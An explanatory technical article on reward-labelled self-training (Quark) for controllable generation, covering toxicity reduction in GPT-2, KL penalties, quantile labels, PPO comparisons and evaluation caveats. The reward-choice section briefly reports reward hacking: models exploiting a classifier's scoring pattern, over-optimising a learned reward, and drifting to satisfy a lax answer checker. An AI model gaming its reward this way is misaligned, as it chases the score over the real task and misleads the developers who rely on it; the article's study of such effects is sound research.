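# Reward-labelled self-training for controllable language model generation

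## What reward-labelled self-training is

Reward-labelled self-training is a method for controlling what a language model writes. A developer samples text from the model and scores each sample with a reward function, which is a classifier, model or rule that grades a finished text for some property. The developer then groups the samples by score, gives each one a reward label for its group, and retrains the model to produce the text given the label. To get text with the property, a user puts the top label, the one for the highest-scoring group, in front of the prompt. The method belongs to the field of controllable text generation. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the field's aim as making a model's output meet conditions such as safety or sentiment without losing fluency, helpfulness or diversity.

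OpenAI trained GPT-2 Large, a model from its 2019 GPT-2 family, on web pages, and the model sometimes continues a harmless half-sentence with an insult or a threat. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) drew 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts, and 52% of the prompts produced at least one toxic continuation. In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) had the same model continue 85,000 other prompts and scored every continuation for toxicity. They sorted the continuations into five equal groups by score and gave each group its own token. They then trained the model to reproduce each continuation with its group's token in front of the prompt, sampled again using the least toxic group's token, and repeated the cycle. With that token in front of the test prompts, the share that produced at least one toxic continuation fell from 52% to 3.5%. The insults stayed in the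 training data, but they were labelled with the tokens of more toxic groups, which are not used at generation time.

### The concepts it uses

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole continuation $y$ after a prompt $x$ is the product of these,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

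and generation consists of drawing one token, appending it and drawing the next. Because each draw is random, one prompt leads to many continuations. A model that produces an insult once in thirty tries will look harmless to most people who try it twice.

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of texts. The usual method, maximum likelihood, adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to minimise $-\sum \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ over that set. This makes the texts in the set more probable, whether they are good or bad, because the loss includes no measure of quality. A reward function $r(x, y)$ can grade a text, but only once it is finished. As Lu and colleagues point out, a toxicity detector gives no token-by-token feedback and its score is not directly differentiable, so gradient descent cannot trace the score back to the weights. Reward-labelled self-training avoids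 this problem by adding the grade to the model's input as a label. The developer then uses ordinary language-model training to minimise $-\sum \log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k)$, where $r_k$ is the label of the reward group that the sample fell into.

The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that scored better than expected and lowers that of the others. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, limits how far a single update can move the model and normally trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. Lu and colleagues count this extra network, which often doubles the number of weights to train, among PPO's main drawbacks.

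Either route can ruin a model's prose in pursuit of the score, so developers often add a KL penalty, a training cost that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the initial model. It takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

which is zero when they match. Suppose the initial model splits its next-token probability evenly between two words and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%. With the initial model as $p$, the divergence is about 0.51; with the trained model as $p$, it is about 0.37. The order matters in practice. Putting the initial model first makes the penalty harshest where the trained model has all but dropped a word that the initial model would have used, while the reverse order punishes a taste for words that the initial model found improbable.

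### Where the idea comes from

The label descends from control codes. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text in which every sequence began with a code for its source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit community. The model learned $p(x \mid c)$, the probability of a text given its code. Given the opening "A knife", it wrote a scene of someone screaming with the horror code and a positive customer review with the reviews code. The codes came from structure already attached to the text, so nobody had to annotate it.

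Some of that structure graded the text, as the star ratings on Amazon reviews did. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) steered CTRL towards positive or negative sentiment by adding a high or low rating to the reviews code, so the rating was in effect a reward label. The steering was weak. In tests by Liu and colleagues in 2021, CTRL aimed at positive sentiment continued neutral prompts positively 62% of the time, against 50% for plain GPT-2. On prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, CTRL's continuations were positive 19% of the time.

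The idea of asking for a *level* of reward comes from a different literature, on agents that play games or move robots. A conventional reinforcement learner predicts how much reward an action will bring. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, instead made the reward part of the input, as a command such as "get lots of reward within at most so much time", and used supervised learning on the agent's past experience to train it to map commands to actions. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) explains why the agent can learn from all of that experience. An action with a mediocre result, though a bad example for an agent that should excel, is a correct example for one told to be mediocre. In the textbook version, from *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a policy $\pi(s, r)$ takes the state and the reward as inputs. Training fits it to the action that earned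 that reward in that state, and the operator sets $r$ to the maximum when using the trained policy.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the idea to the transformer, the architecture behind language models. They trained it to predict the next action from the desired return and past states and actions, and it matched or beat strong model-free methods on Atari games and other standard tasks. The model learned offline, from a fixed stock of recorded play. Because reward arrives at many points in a game, the label has to be a return-to-go, the sum of the rewards still to come. The formal definition in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) also includes a separate function for choosing the return to request at each state and step. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, argue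 that only the latest return-to-go affects the next action, and they got better results after removing the earlier ones from the transformer's input. Text generation in the Quark setting avoids most of this complexity because the reward function grades each continuation once, at the end, so one label covers the whole continuation.

Bayes' rule makes plain what conditioning on a reward does. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the reward-conditioned policy as a reweighted version of the behaviour that produced the data. Carried over to text, the formula is

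$$p(y \mid x, r) = \frac{p(r \mid x, y)}{p(r \mid x)}\; p(y \mid x).$$

Conditioning on a label raises the old model's probability for a continuation if that continuation is more likely than average to earn the label, and lowers it otherwise. A continuation that the old model would practically never write therefore stays very rare, whatever the label. A fixed dataset allows only one such reweighting, apart from whatever the network generalises beyond its data. Developers run the method in a loop because sampling afresh under the top label gives them a better $p(y \mid x)$ to reweight in the next round.

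The last ingredient is the KL penalty. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), used PPO to tune a language model on a reward learned from human judgements. As Lu and colleagues set it out, the penalty entered through the reward,

$$\tilde r = r - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta}{p_0},$$

with $p_0$ the initial model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. A text that the trained model finds far more probable than the initial model did loses part of its reward. Lu and colleagues kept the tie to the initial model, computed it exactly at each token as part of the training loss, and dropped PPO.

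### Labelling, filtering and text that already exists

Reward-labelled self-training differs from related methods in where the training text comes from and what happens to low-scoring text. It trains the model on its own samples, keeping all of them and labelling each with its reward. Filtered self-training also uses the model's own samples but discards the poor ones, usually without labelling the rest. The model therefore never trains on bad continuations marked as bad, and the user has no label to adjust afterwards. CTRL used labelled text that people had already written, so its labels describe how people wrote in particular parts of the web, and the training data doesn't include the model's own mistakes.

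Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, tried both labelling and filtering existing text to train the small version of GPT-2 further. For labelling, they began each web document with a token marking it as toxic or non-toxic, continued training on about 150,000 of these documents, and generated with the non-toxic token. For filtering, they continued training on non-toxic documents alone. Before this training, 48% of harmless prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25. The share fell to 44% with labelling and 23% with filtering.

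| Training text | Keep all of it, with labels | Keep only the good part |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own samples | Reward-conditioned training, as in Lu and colleagues | Filtered self-training |
| Text that already exists | Control codes, as in Keskar and colleagues; toxicity tokens, as in Gehman and colleagues | Further training on non-toxic web text, as in Gehman and colleagues |

Self-generated data may not explain the whole difference between the 44% and Quark's 3.5%, because Lu and colleagues also used a larger model, trained on prompts from the same collection as the test prompts, graded short continuations instead of whole documents, and went through many rounds. Still, the 44% shows that a label in the input guarantees very little by itself.

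### The toxicity test

Most of these figures come from one test that Gehman and colleagues built in 2020. They took 100,000 sentences from a large collection of English web text, 25,000 from each of four bands of toxicity, and cut each sentence in half. The first halves, which average about 12 tokens, became the prompts. Roughly 77,000 of them are non-toxic. For each prompt, the model generates 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens using nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Liu and colleagues selected 10,000 of the non-toxic prompts, which Lu and colleagues later reused.

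Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, then gives each continuation a toxicity score $s$ between 0 and 1. Two numbers summarise $N$ prompts. Average maximum toxicity takes the worst of the 25 continuations for each prompt and averages over prompts,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_{i \le 25} s(y_{ij}),$$

and toxicity probability is the share of prompts whose worst continuation scores 0.5 or more. Both are deliberately harsh. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, drew a single continuation per prompt from the small GPT-2 and found about 4.2% toxic. If every prompt carried that same risk, 25 draws would turn up a toxic continuation for about 66% of prompts. Gehman and colleagues measured 48%, which suggests that the risk gathers on some prompts more than others, although the two teams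 used the scorer nearly six years apart.

A model could pass the test by writing gibberish or repeating one bland sentence, so the test has two further measures. The first is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token under a scoring model, here the larger GPT-2 XL. A perplexity of 12 means the scoring model's average uncertainty was about that of a choice among 12 equally likely tokens. Gibberish raises perplexity, but repetition can keep it low, so the second measure is the share of distinct n-grams, which is the number of different runs of $n$ consecutive words divided by the number of words in the text. For example, "The cat saw the cat" has three different two-word runs in five words, a share of 0.6.

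Lu and colleagues report that average maximum toxicity fell from 0.527 to 0.196, perplexity rose from 11.31 to 12.47, and the share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.85 to 0.80. Their PPO baseline came close, with a toxicity probability of 4.4% against 3.5% for their own method. They give no error bars.

The perplexities reported for Quark and its rivals are not directly comparable. Lu and colleagues measured 12.47 for Quark but copied the figures for rival methods, such as 32.41 for DExperts, from Liu and colleagues, who had measured the same GPT-2 Large at 25.45. Relative to the baseline in each method's own paper, DExperts raised perplexity by 27% and Quark by 10%. Quark still does better, but the gap is much smaller than in the raw figures.

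The toxicity scores have a similar problem, because Jigsaw sometimes retrains the scorer without announcing it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the original prompts in February 2023 and found 49% fewer toxic ones. For one 2022 detoxification method, average maximum toxicity dropped from 33.2% to 23.6% on identical text. Lu and colleagues queried the scorer between January and May 2022 but took the GPT-2 baseline from the 2021 paper, so some of the reported improvement may come from changes in the scorer. Most of the improvement would remain even after a shift of that size.

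A second worry is that Perspective supplied both the training reward and the test score, and it is moderately reliable at best. When three members of the RealToxicityPrompts team rated 100 GPT-2 outputs themselves, they agreed with Perspective 80% of the time. Human ratings in the Quark study provide a partial check. Raters compared pairs of continuations and found Quark's less toxic in 21% of cases and GPT-2's less toxic in 7%.

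Nobody will be able to rerun the test in its original form after December 31, 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of service for the Perspective API. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the tool, and conclude in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that its scores will then be impossible to recover or verify. They have released scores for 5.9 million text snippets so that researchers can keep studying it. Anyone who tests a new method after the shutdown will need a different scorer. To compare the method with the results of 2020 to 2022, they will also have to run the old continuations through that scorer, which is possible only where those continuations were published.

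## How one round of training works

Lu and colleagues class Quark (Quantized Reward Konditioning) as an online, off-policy reinforcement learning algorithm. It is online because the model keeps generating new samples during training, and off-policy because updates may also use samples from earlier versions of the model.

### The steps

A developer starts with a pretrained model, a set of prompts and a reward function, and proceeds as follows:

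1. The initial model writes a continuation for every prompt. The reward function scores each one, and the developer stores the prompt, continuation and score in the data pool. (Existing texts, for example from a supervised dataset, can fill the pool instead.)
2. The developer sorts the whole pool by reward and cuts it into $K$ quantiles, groups of equal size.
3. Each quantile gets its own reward label, a token new to the model's vocabulary. The developer puts this token in front of the prompt of every sample in the quantile.
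4. The model trains on labelled samples from all $K$ quantiles for a few hundred updates, under a KL penalty that ties it to the initial model.
5. With the top label in front of each prompt, the model writes new continuations. The developer scores them, adds them to the pool and goes back to step 2.

In the toxicity experiment, which took about 100 GPU-hours, Lu and colleagues ran 8,000 updates of 128 samples each and sampled new texts 16 times, or about once every 500 updates. If each round of sampling covers all 85,000 prompts, as in the pseudocode, the pool grows by 85,000 texts a round, while training draws only 64,000 between rounds. Even a text from the first pool is then drawn only about twice in the whole run.

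A label token has no meaning at the start. Training adjusts its embedding, the vector of numbers that the model receives in place of the token, along with the model's other weights. Lu and colleagues point out that a developer could erase the embeddings of the low-scoring labels before publishing a model, so that nobody can use those labels to request toxic text. They don't claim that this would entirely stop the model from producing it.

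The labels are relative to the current pool, which the developer re-sorts every round, so a continuation that had the top label early on can fall into a lower quantile once better ones are added. Lu and colleagues found that toxicity fell during training under every label, including the worst one, and that at any given moment a better label still gave less toxic text.

Sorting also needs samples that differ in reward. In a second experiment, on repetitive text, Lu and colleagues generated half of the samples with nucleus sampling and half with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Greedy decoding produces more repetition, so the pool ranged from varied to very repetitive text.

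### The loss

In step 4 the developer adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}^k|} \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}^k} \Big[ \log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) - \beta \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}_t(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) \Big].$$

The two averages in front of the brackets correspond to choosing one of the $K$ quantiles with equal chance, then choosing a stored prompt and continuation from that quantile, $\mathcal{D}^k$, as a training sample. The first term in the brackets is the ordinary language-model objective, with the label $r_k$ in the input.

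The second term is the KL penalty. At every position $t$ in the stored continuation, the trained model and the initial model $p_0$ each assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and $\mathrm{KL}_t$ compares the two distributions. The initial model gets the prompt without a label. Lu and colleagues call this the exact KL because it sums over the vocabulary instead of using only the token that appears in the text. Their default for $\beta$, the strength of the penalty, is 0.05.

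A little calculus shows how strong that is. Take one partial text, and let $q(v)$ be the share of training samples with label $k$ that continue it with token $v$. If the model can fit any set of probabilities, the loss at that point is lowest when

$$p_\theta(v) = \frac{q(v) + \beta\, p_0(v)}{1 + \beta}.$$

The penalty therefore has the same effect as mixing the initial model's predictions into the training data. With $\beta = 0.05$, the mixture is about 95% labelled samples and 5% initial-model predictions, so a 20-token continuation contains on average about one token from the initial model. The mixing also keeps the probability of every token that the initial model would use above zero.

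This depends on $p_0$ coming first in the KL. Lu and colleagues' sample code for the loss passes the two models to PyTorch's KL function in the opposite order, which computes $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_0)$, so their experiments may have used either version. The difference is large for tokens that never occur in the labelled samples. At $\beta = 0.05$, the reversed penalty would let their probability fall almost to zero, whereas the penalty in the equation holds it at about a twentieth of its original value. Anyone who reimplements the method should check the order of the arguments.

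### What the label does to the probabilities

When the labels are quantiles, the Bayes formula given earlier puts a limit on what one round can do. For one prompt $x$, let $p(y \mid x)$ be the share of its continuations in the pool that are $y$. In the first round, given enough samples, this is just the initial model's probability. Let $P(k \mid x, y)$ be the chance that a copy of $y$ lands in quantile $k$. It is usually 0 or 1, but copies of the same text can straddle the line between two quantiles. Let $P(k \mid x)$ be the share of all the prompt's continuations that land there. The probability of drawing $y$ and finding it in quantile $k$ equals both $p(y \mid x)\, P(k \mid x, y)$ and $P(k \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, k)$, so

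$$p(y \mid x, k) = p(y \mid x)\, \frac{P(k \mid x, y)}{P(k \mid x)}.$$

The formula doesn't give a direct way to generate text, because computing $P(k \mid x, y)$ requires a finished text. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula with written feedback as the labels, and proves that maximum-likelihood training on labelled samples leads to it. The average log-likelihood of the samples with a given label is highest when the model gives each text a probability equal to its share of those samples, and the formula gives these shares.

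Suppose the developer sorts each prompt's continuations separately, so that every quantile holds a $1/K$ share of them. Then $P(k \mid x) = 1/K$, and since $P(k \mid x, y)$ can't exceed 1,

$$p(y \mid x, k) \le K\, p(y \mid x).$$

No output can become more than $K$ times as likely in one round. With five quantiles, a continuation that the model writes once in a million tries can rise to once in 200,000. The same inequality limits how far the whole distribution moves:

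$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, k) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \sum_y p(y \mid x, k) \log \frac{p(y \mid x, k)}{p(y \mid x)} \le \log K,$$

which is 1.61 for $K = 5$. When no text straddles the line, the divergence is exactly $\log K$.

Luo and colleagues connect this to reinforcement learning by showing that $p(y \mid x, k)$ also maximises the average of $\log P(k \mid x, y)$ minus its KL divergence from the distribution that produced the samples. For clean quantiles, the logarithm is zero inside the group and minus infinity outside it. So among all distributions that produce only top-quantile text, the top label gives the one with the smallest KL divergence from the model's existing distribution.

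However, Quark sorts the whole pool at once, so the limit of $K$ holds only on average. A prompt that nearly always leads to insults may have 1% of its continuations in the top quantile, so the top label can multiply their probability by as much as 100. For a bland prompt with 60% of its continuations in that quantile, the factor is at most 1.7. The top label has to raise probabilities the most on prompts for which the pool has the fewest good examples, and there the model has to generalise from other prompts.

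Bayes' rule also explains how one grade for a whole text can steer single words. Applied to the next token, it gives

$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, k) = p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\, \frac{P(k \mid x, y_{\le t})}{P(k \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose a half-written sentence has a 20% chance of landing in the top quantile. If an insulting next word cuts that chance to 1%, the top label makes that word one-twentieth as likely. If a harmless word raises the chance to 25%, the label makes it 1.25 times as likely. The model has to learn these chances from the labels of many finished texts, so it learns only indirectly that one word was the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (2024), a different algorithm converged significantly more slowly when the feedback covered whole sentences instead of single tokens.

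### Two rounds with four outputs

Suppose one prompt has only four possible continuations:

| Output | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Before training, the average reward is 0.42. The developer samples many continuations of this prompt, sorts them by reward and divides them into fifths. C and D together make up 20% of the pool, so they fill the top fifth, of which C is 75% and D is 25%. A model that has learned the labels perfectly produces C and D in the same proportions when given the top label, so its average reward is $0.75 \times 0.80 + 0.25 \times 0.95 = 0.84$. Both outputs are now five times as likely as before, which is the largest increase possible with five quantiles.

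The developer now doubles the pool by sampling new continuations under the top label. D then makes up $(0.05 + 0.25)/2 = 15\%$ of the pool and C makes up $(0.15 + 0.75)/2 = 45\%$. After re-sorting, the top fifth contains all of D, and C fills the rest. Continuations with the top label are now 75% D and 25% C, with an average reward of 0.91.

The other labels change as well:

| Reward label | Average reward after first sort | Average reward after second sort |
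|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Third | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Fourth | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Bottom | 0.20 | 0.20 |

C is now common enough to fill the second and third fifths. A user who liked the middle of the round-one range could no longer get it from the third label. Lu and colleagues saw the same drift when toxicity fell for all of their labels.

D went from 5% to 25% to 75%, so it is 15 times as likely as at the start, the most that two rounds allow. With five quantiles, if every round adds as many samples as the first pool held, an output can become at most 5, 15, 35 and 70 times as likely as under the initial model after one, two, three and four rounds. The old samples slow this growth by diluting the new ones. If a developer emptied the pool before each round, the limits would be 5, 25, 125 and 625.

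The model gains reward but loses variety. The initial model could produce four different outputs, but under the top label it now produces only two. After one more round, D makes up 35% of the pool, which is more than enough to fill the top fifth, so under that label the model gives D every time. The labels don't prevent this, because D is the best output and the sort ignores how often a text already occurs.

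The arithmetic assumes that the model fits the labelled samples perfectly and that there is no KL penalty. With a penalty of $\beta = 0.05$, and each output treated as a single token, A and B together have about 4% of the probability after the first round, and the average reward falls from 0.84 to 0.82. The example also assumes many samples per prompt. Quark's pseudocode draws one continuation per prompt per round, so D would appear in the first pool for only one in twenty prompts like this one. The model would have to learn what C and D have in common from continuations of other prompts.

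### How this differs from PPO

In the version of PPO that *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) sets out, the current model writes a batch of texts and a reward model scores them. The score goes to the last token of each text, and the other tokens get zero. An extra output of the network, the value head, predicts from each partial text $s_t$ how much reward will follow, $V(s_t)$. The algorithm then computes

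$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

for every token, with $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards. A positive $\delta_t$ means that the text has taken a better turn than the value head predicted. Working backwards from the end, the algorithm combines these differences into an advantage for each token, and the update raises or lowers the token's probability accordingly.

The predicted value serves as a baseline. A reward of 0.6 is good if the model usually gets 0.3 and bad if it usually gets 0.9, and without that comparison the updates are very noisy. Lu and colleagues get the comparison by sorting texts by reward, so they need no value network. The sort uses only the order of the rewards, so squaring them (if they are all positive) would change nothing. The developer therefore doesn't have to tune the scale of the reward, but the sort also discards the size of the differences,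 so a tiny improvement and a huge one can both move a text up one quantile. Quark's comparison is also cruder because it ranks texts from easy and hard prompts together in one pool, while a value network predicts the usual reward for each prompt.

Quark also has no clipping, which PPO uses to limit each update. Without such a limit, policy-gradient updates keep raising the probability of whatever scored well. Likelihood training on a fixed set of labelled texts stops changing the model once its probabilities match the proportions in the data, until the next re-sort. This training makes a bad text more likely under its own label. The text becomes less likely under the top label only because the model learns to tell the labels apart, not because training lowers its probability directly.

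Lu and colleagues therefore drop two of PPO's settings, the clipping radius and the schedule that adapts the KL penalty during training. Their method has three settings of its own: the number of quantiles, $\beta$ and how often to sample. The penalty still requires keeping a frozen copy of the initial model in memory.

### Which settings matter

Lu and colleagues tested these choices in 2022 on the toxicity task with GPT-2 Large. They report that they lacked the resources for enough repeat runs to get stable confidence intervals, so small differences between variants are weak evidence. Their default uses the exact KL penalty and conditions sampling on the top label, and each other row changes one setting.

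| Variant | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.194 | 3.5% | 12.72 | 0.79 |
| No KL penalty | 0.192 | 3.1% | 13.29 | 0.79 |
| Approximate KL penalty | 0.194 | 3.8% | 13.86 | 0.80 |
| Sampling under random labels | 0.286 | 10.9% | 12.40 | 0.80 |
| Sampling from the initial model | 0.291 | 18.3% | 12.53 | 0.78 |

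**Number of quantiles.** More quantiles gave lower toxicity and slightly worse language. With more quantiles, the top label covers a smaller, higher-reward share of the outputs, and the limit of $\log K$ on the movement per round rises. In the four-output example, the top label would average a reward of 0.64 with two quantiles, and with twenty it would reach 0.95 by producing only D. Lu and colleagues tried values between 2 and 10 and chose 5. The effect may be specific to quantiles that serve as labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* uses quantiles to process the rewards before adding noise to them, and there the number of quantiles made no significant difference to the final performance.

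**The KL penalty.** Raising $\beta$ lowered perplexity and slightly increased toxicity, as one would expect from a penalty that mixes the initial model back in. The comparison between exact and approximate KL is harder to interpret. Reinforcement learning usually relies on the approximate kind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the penalty at token $t$ as

$$\beta \left( \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right),$$

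which looks only at the token that the model actually wrote. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains the shortcut: training already averages over many sampled tokens, and that average turns the log-ratio into the KL divergence without any sum over the vocabulary.

The shortcut needs tokens that the current model has just written, and Quark trains on stored texts from many versions of the model. Lu and colleagues found that the approximate penalty hurt both toxicity and fluency compared with no penalty, and they suspect noise in the estimate. There may be a simpler reason. If the log-ratio merely takes the place of the exact KL in the loss, the bracket becomes

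$$\log p_\theta - \beta \log \frac{p_0}{p_\theta} = (1 + \beta) \log p_\theta - \beta \log p_0.$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the approximate penalty only scales up the likelihood term by 5% and doesn't hold the model back. On that reading, the run with the approximate penalty is close to a repeat of the run without one, and their 0.57 gap in perplexity is roughly what chance produces. The exact penalty's advantage over no penalty is also 0.57, so the trend across values of $\beta$ is better evidence than this table that the penalty works.

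With the number of updates fixed at 8,000, more frequent sampling reduced toxicity and increased diversity, while perplexity first fell and then rose. Lu and colleagues suggest that a larger pool at first protects the model from overfitting, but that the push for lower toxicity later starts to reduce fluency. They tried between 1 and 16 rounds of sampling and chose 16, the highest, so more rounds might have done better. Each round requires a pass over the prompts and a call to the reward function for every new text. Perspective API limits how many texts a user can submit, and the team had to ask for a larger quota.

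**Which label to sample under.** This choice made by far the largest difference in the table. When the model wrote its new samples under a label drawn at random, average maximum toxicity came out at 0.286 instead of 0.194. Lu and colleagues explain that random labels spread the sampling evenly and make it less likely to find better texts. The Bayes formula makes the point more sharply. With quantiles taken per prompt, averaging over all $K$ labels gives

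$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K}\, p(y \mid x, k) = p(y \mid x),$$

which is the distribution the pool already had. In the four-output example, a second round under random labels would add 50% A, 30% B, 15% C and 5% D, and the top label would stay at 0.84 forever. Sampling from the initial model every time would do exactly the same.

The measured results fit this fairly well, with 0.286 for random labels and 0.291 for the initial model. However, random labels did clearly better on toxicity probability, at 10.9% against 18.3%. This may be because the whole pool is sorted at once. A prompt that leads to toxic text has few continuations in the top quantile, so a label drawn evenly from five is the top one more often than the prompt's own samples fall in that quantile, and the pool improves a little for these prompts.

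Later methods that replace the token with written feedback keep this part of the loop. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) samples responses conditioned on the feedback that the developer wants to see. Luo and colleagues do the same in their online stage, then get new feedback on each response before training the model on it.

Random labels can still be useful where the training signal comes from differences between samples. *RC-GRPO* (2026) trains agents that call software tools over several turns. It builds on GRPO, a relative of PPO in which the model makes a group of attempts at the same task and each attempt's advantage is calculated by comparing its reward with the group's average. If all the attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. RC-GRPO therefore draws a reward label at random for each attempt, so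 that a group contains both good and bad ones. Quark does not need that variety within a round, because its pool still holds the bad samples from earlier rounds.

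## Choosing the reward and the form of the label

### What to score

Anything that grades a finished text can serve as the reward function. Common choices are a classifier, a preference model, a rule and a language-model judge, and each makes different errors. The training loop amplifies these errors, because texts that score well by mistake enter the top group and each new round adds more like them.

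A classifier learns from texts that people have already sorted, for example into toxic and non-toxic comments, and it runs fast enough to score every sample. *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* warns that a model trained on a classifier's raw scores can learn to exploit its scoring pattern, and may then write less varied text. Results in the same paper suggest how much the choice of scorer matters. In earlier experiments, with Perspective as both the training reward and the test, Quark reached a toxicity probability of 3.5% and PPO 4.4%. The 2024 experiments kept Perspective for the test but used a different classifier for training, built on comments from a Kaggle competition. Quark's figure there was 11.8% and PPO's was 13.0%. If these two baselines trained on the Kaggle classifier, as seems likely, then some of their original success came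 from training on the same scorer used in the test. Differences in tuning could account for the rest of the gap.

A preference model learns from pairs of texts in which a person marked the better one, so it can grade qualities that are hard to define by category, such as how good a summary is. Its scores are reliable only on text like its training data, and the language model's outputs move away from such text as training goes on. To address this, Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, train the language model until it starts to over-optimise the learned reward, then collect fresh expert feedback on its current outputs, update the reward model and resume training. With Claude Haiku 4.5, one version of this procedure recovered all of the performance with a tenth of the expert samples. A developer who updates the reward function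 during a Quark-style run would also have to rescore the data pool, because otherwise it would be sorted by scores on two different scales.

Rules suit tasks with checkable answers, and they fail when they omit a requirement. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, trained small models on maths problems with a checker that looked for the final answer inside a box, a standard mathematical format. If it found no box, it accepted the last number in the text. During training, the models gradually stopped boxing their answers. A checker that accepted only boxed answers removed this drift without lowering accuracy.

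A language-model judge works from written instructions, so it can grade properties for which nobody has collected examples. But its scores depend on the wording of those instructions and can reflect preferences that people don't share. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (ALT) notes both problems with its judge, GPT-3.5. The ALT team also trained only on summaries that ended before the length limit, partly because GPT-4, which compared the finished systems, tends to prefer longer answers.

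### How to group the scores

Quark sorts all the texts in the pool together, whatever prompt they came from. Suppose the pool holds equal numbers of continuations for only two prompts. One prompt is about the weather, and its continuations score between 0.01 and 0.05 for toxicity. The other is the start of a quarrel, and its continuations score between 0.2 and 0.9. If the developer splits the sorted pool in half, all the weather continuations get the better label and all the quarrel continuations get the worse one. The prompt alone then determines the label, so the model can ignore the label when predicting the continuation. A user who puts the better label in front of the quarrel prompt gives the model a combination that never occurred in training.

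Real pools are less extreme, and the Bayes formula shows how much is lost. If each text falls into exactly one group, label $k$ moves the model by a KL divergence of $-\log P(k \mid x)$. Averaged over the labels that the prompt's own samples receive, this is

$$\sum_k P(k \mid x)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, k) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x)\big) = -\sum_k P(k \mid x) \log P(k \mid x),$$

the entropy of the labels for that prompt. With five equal groups within the prompt, it reaches its maximum of $\log 5$, or 1.61. If 96% of a bland prompt's continuations fall into the top group and 1% into each of the others, it is only 0.22.

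Sorting each prompt's samples separately avoids this. ALT did so when it adapted Quark to summarising Reddit posts. For each post, ALT sampled 96 summaries from the model, sorted them by reward, divided them into fifths and trained on two drawn at random from each fifth. The paper calls this change crucial for training but reports no comparison with a run without it. The change isn't necessary for every task, since both Quark and ALT reduced toxicity with quantiles over the whole pool.

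Computing quantiles within each prompt requires many samples per prompt. Each round required 196,608 summaries for 2,048 posts. Generating them took only about ten minutes on eight consumer graphics cards, compared with three to four hours for the training that followed.

A less obvious drawback is that the top label no longer has an absolute meaning. It marks the best fifth of what the model writes for a given prompt, and for a nasty prompt even that fifth may be nasty. When all 96 summaries are about equally good, which ones are labelled excellent or horrible depends on small errors in the reward. GRPO makes no update when all the rewards in a group are identical, but sorting into quantiles still gives the samples different labels.

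In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) labelled existing documents for training, but their judge gave nearly every document in carefully selected collections a similar grade. They had the judge compare documents in pairs instead, with seven comparisons for each document, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which turns wins and losses into a score for each document. They then set the boundaries between five quality levels by hand. Comparing pairs makes the ranking finer, but it can't create differences in quality that the documents lack.

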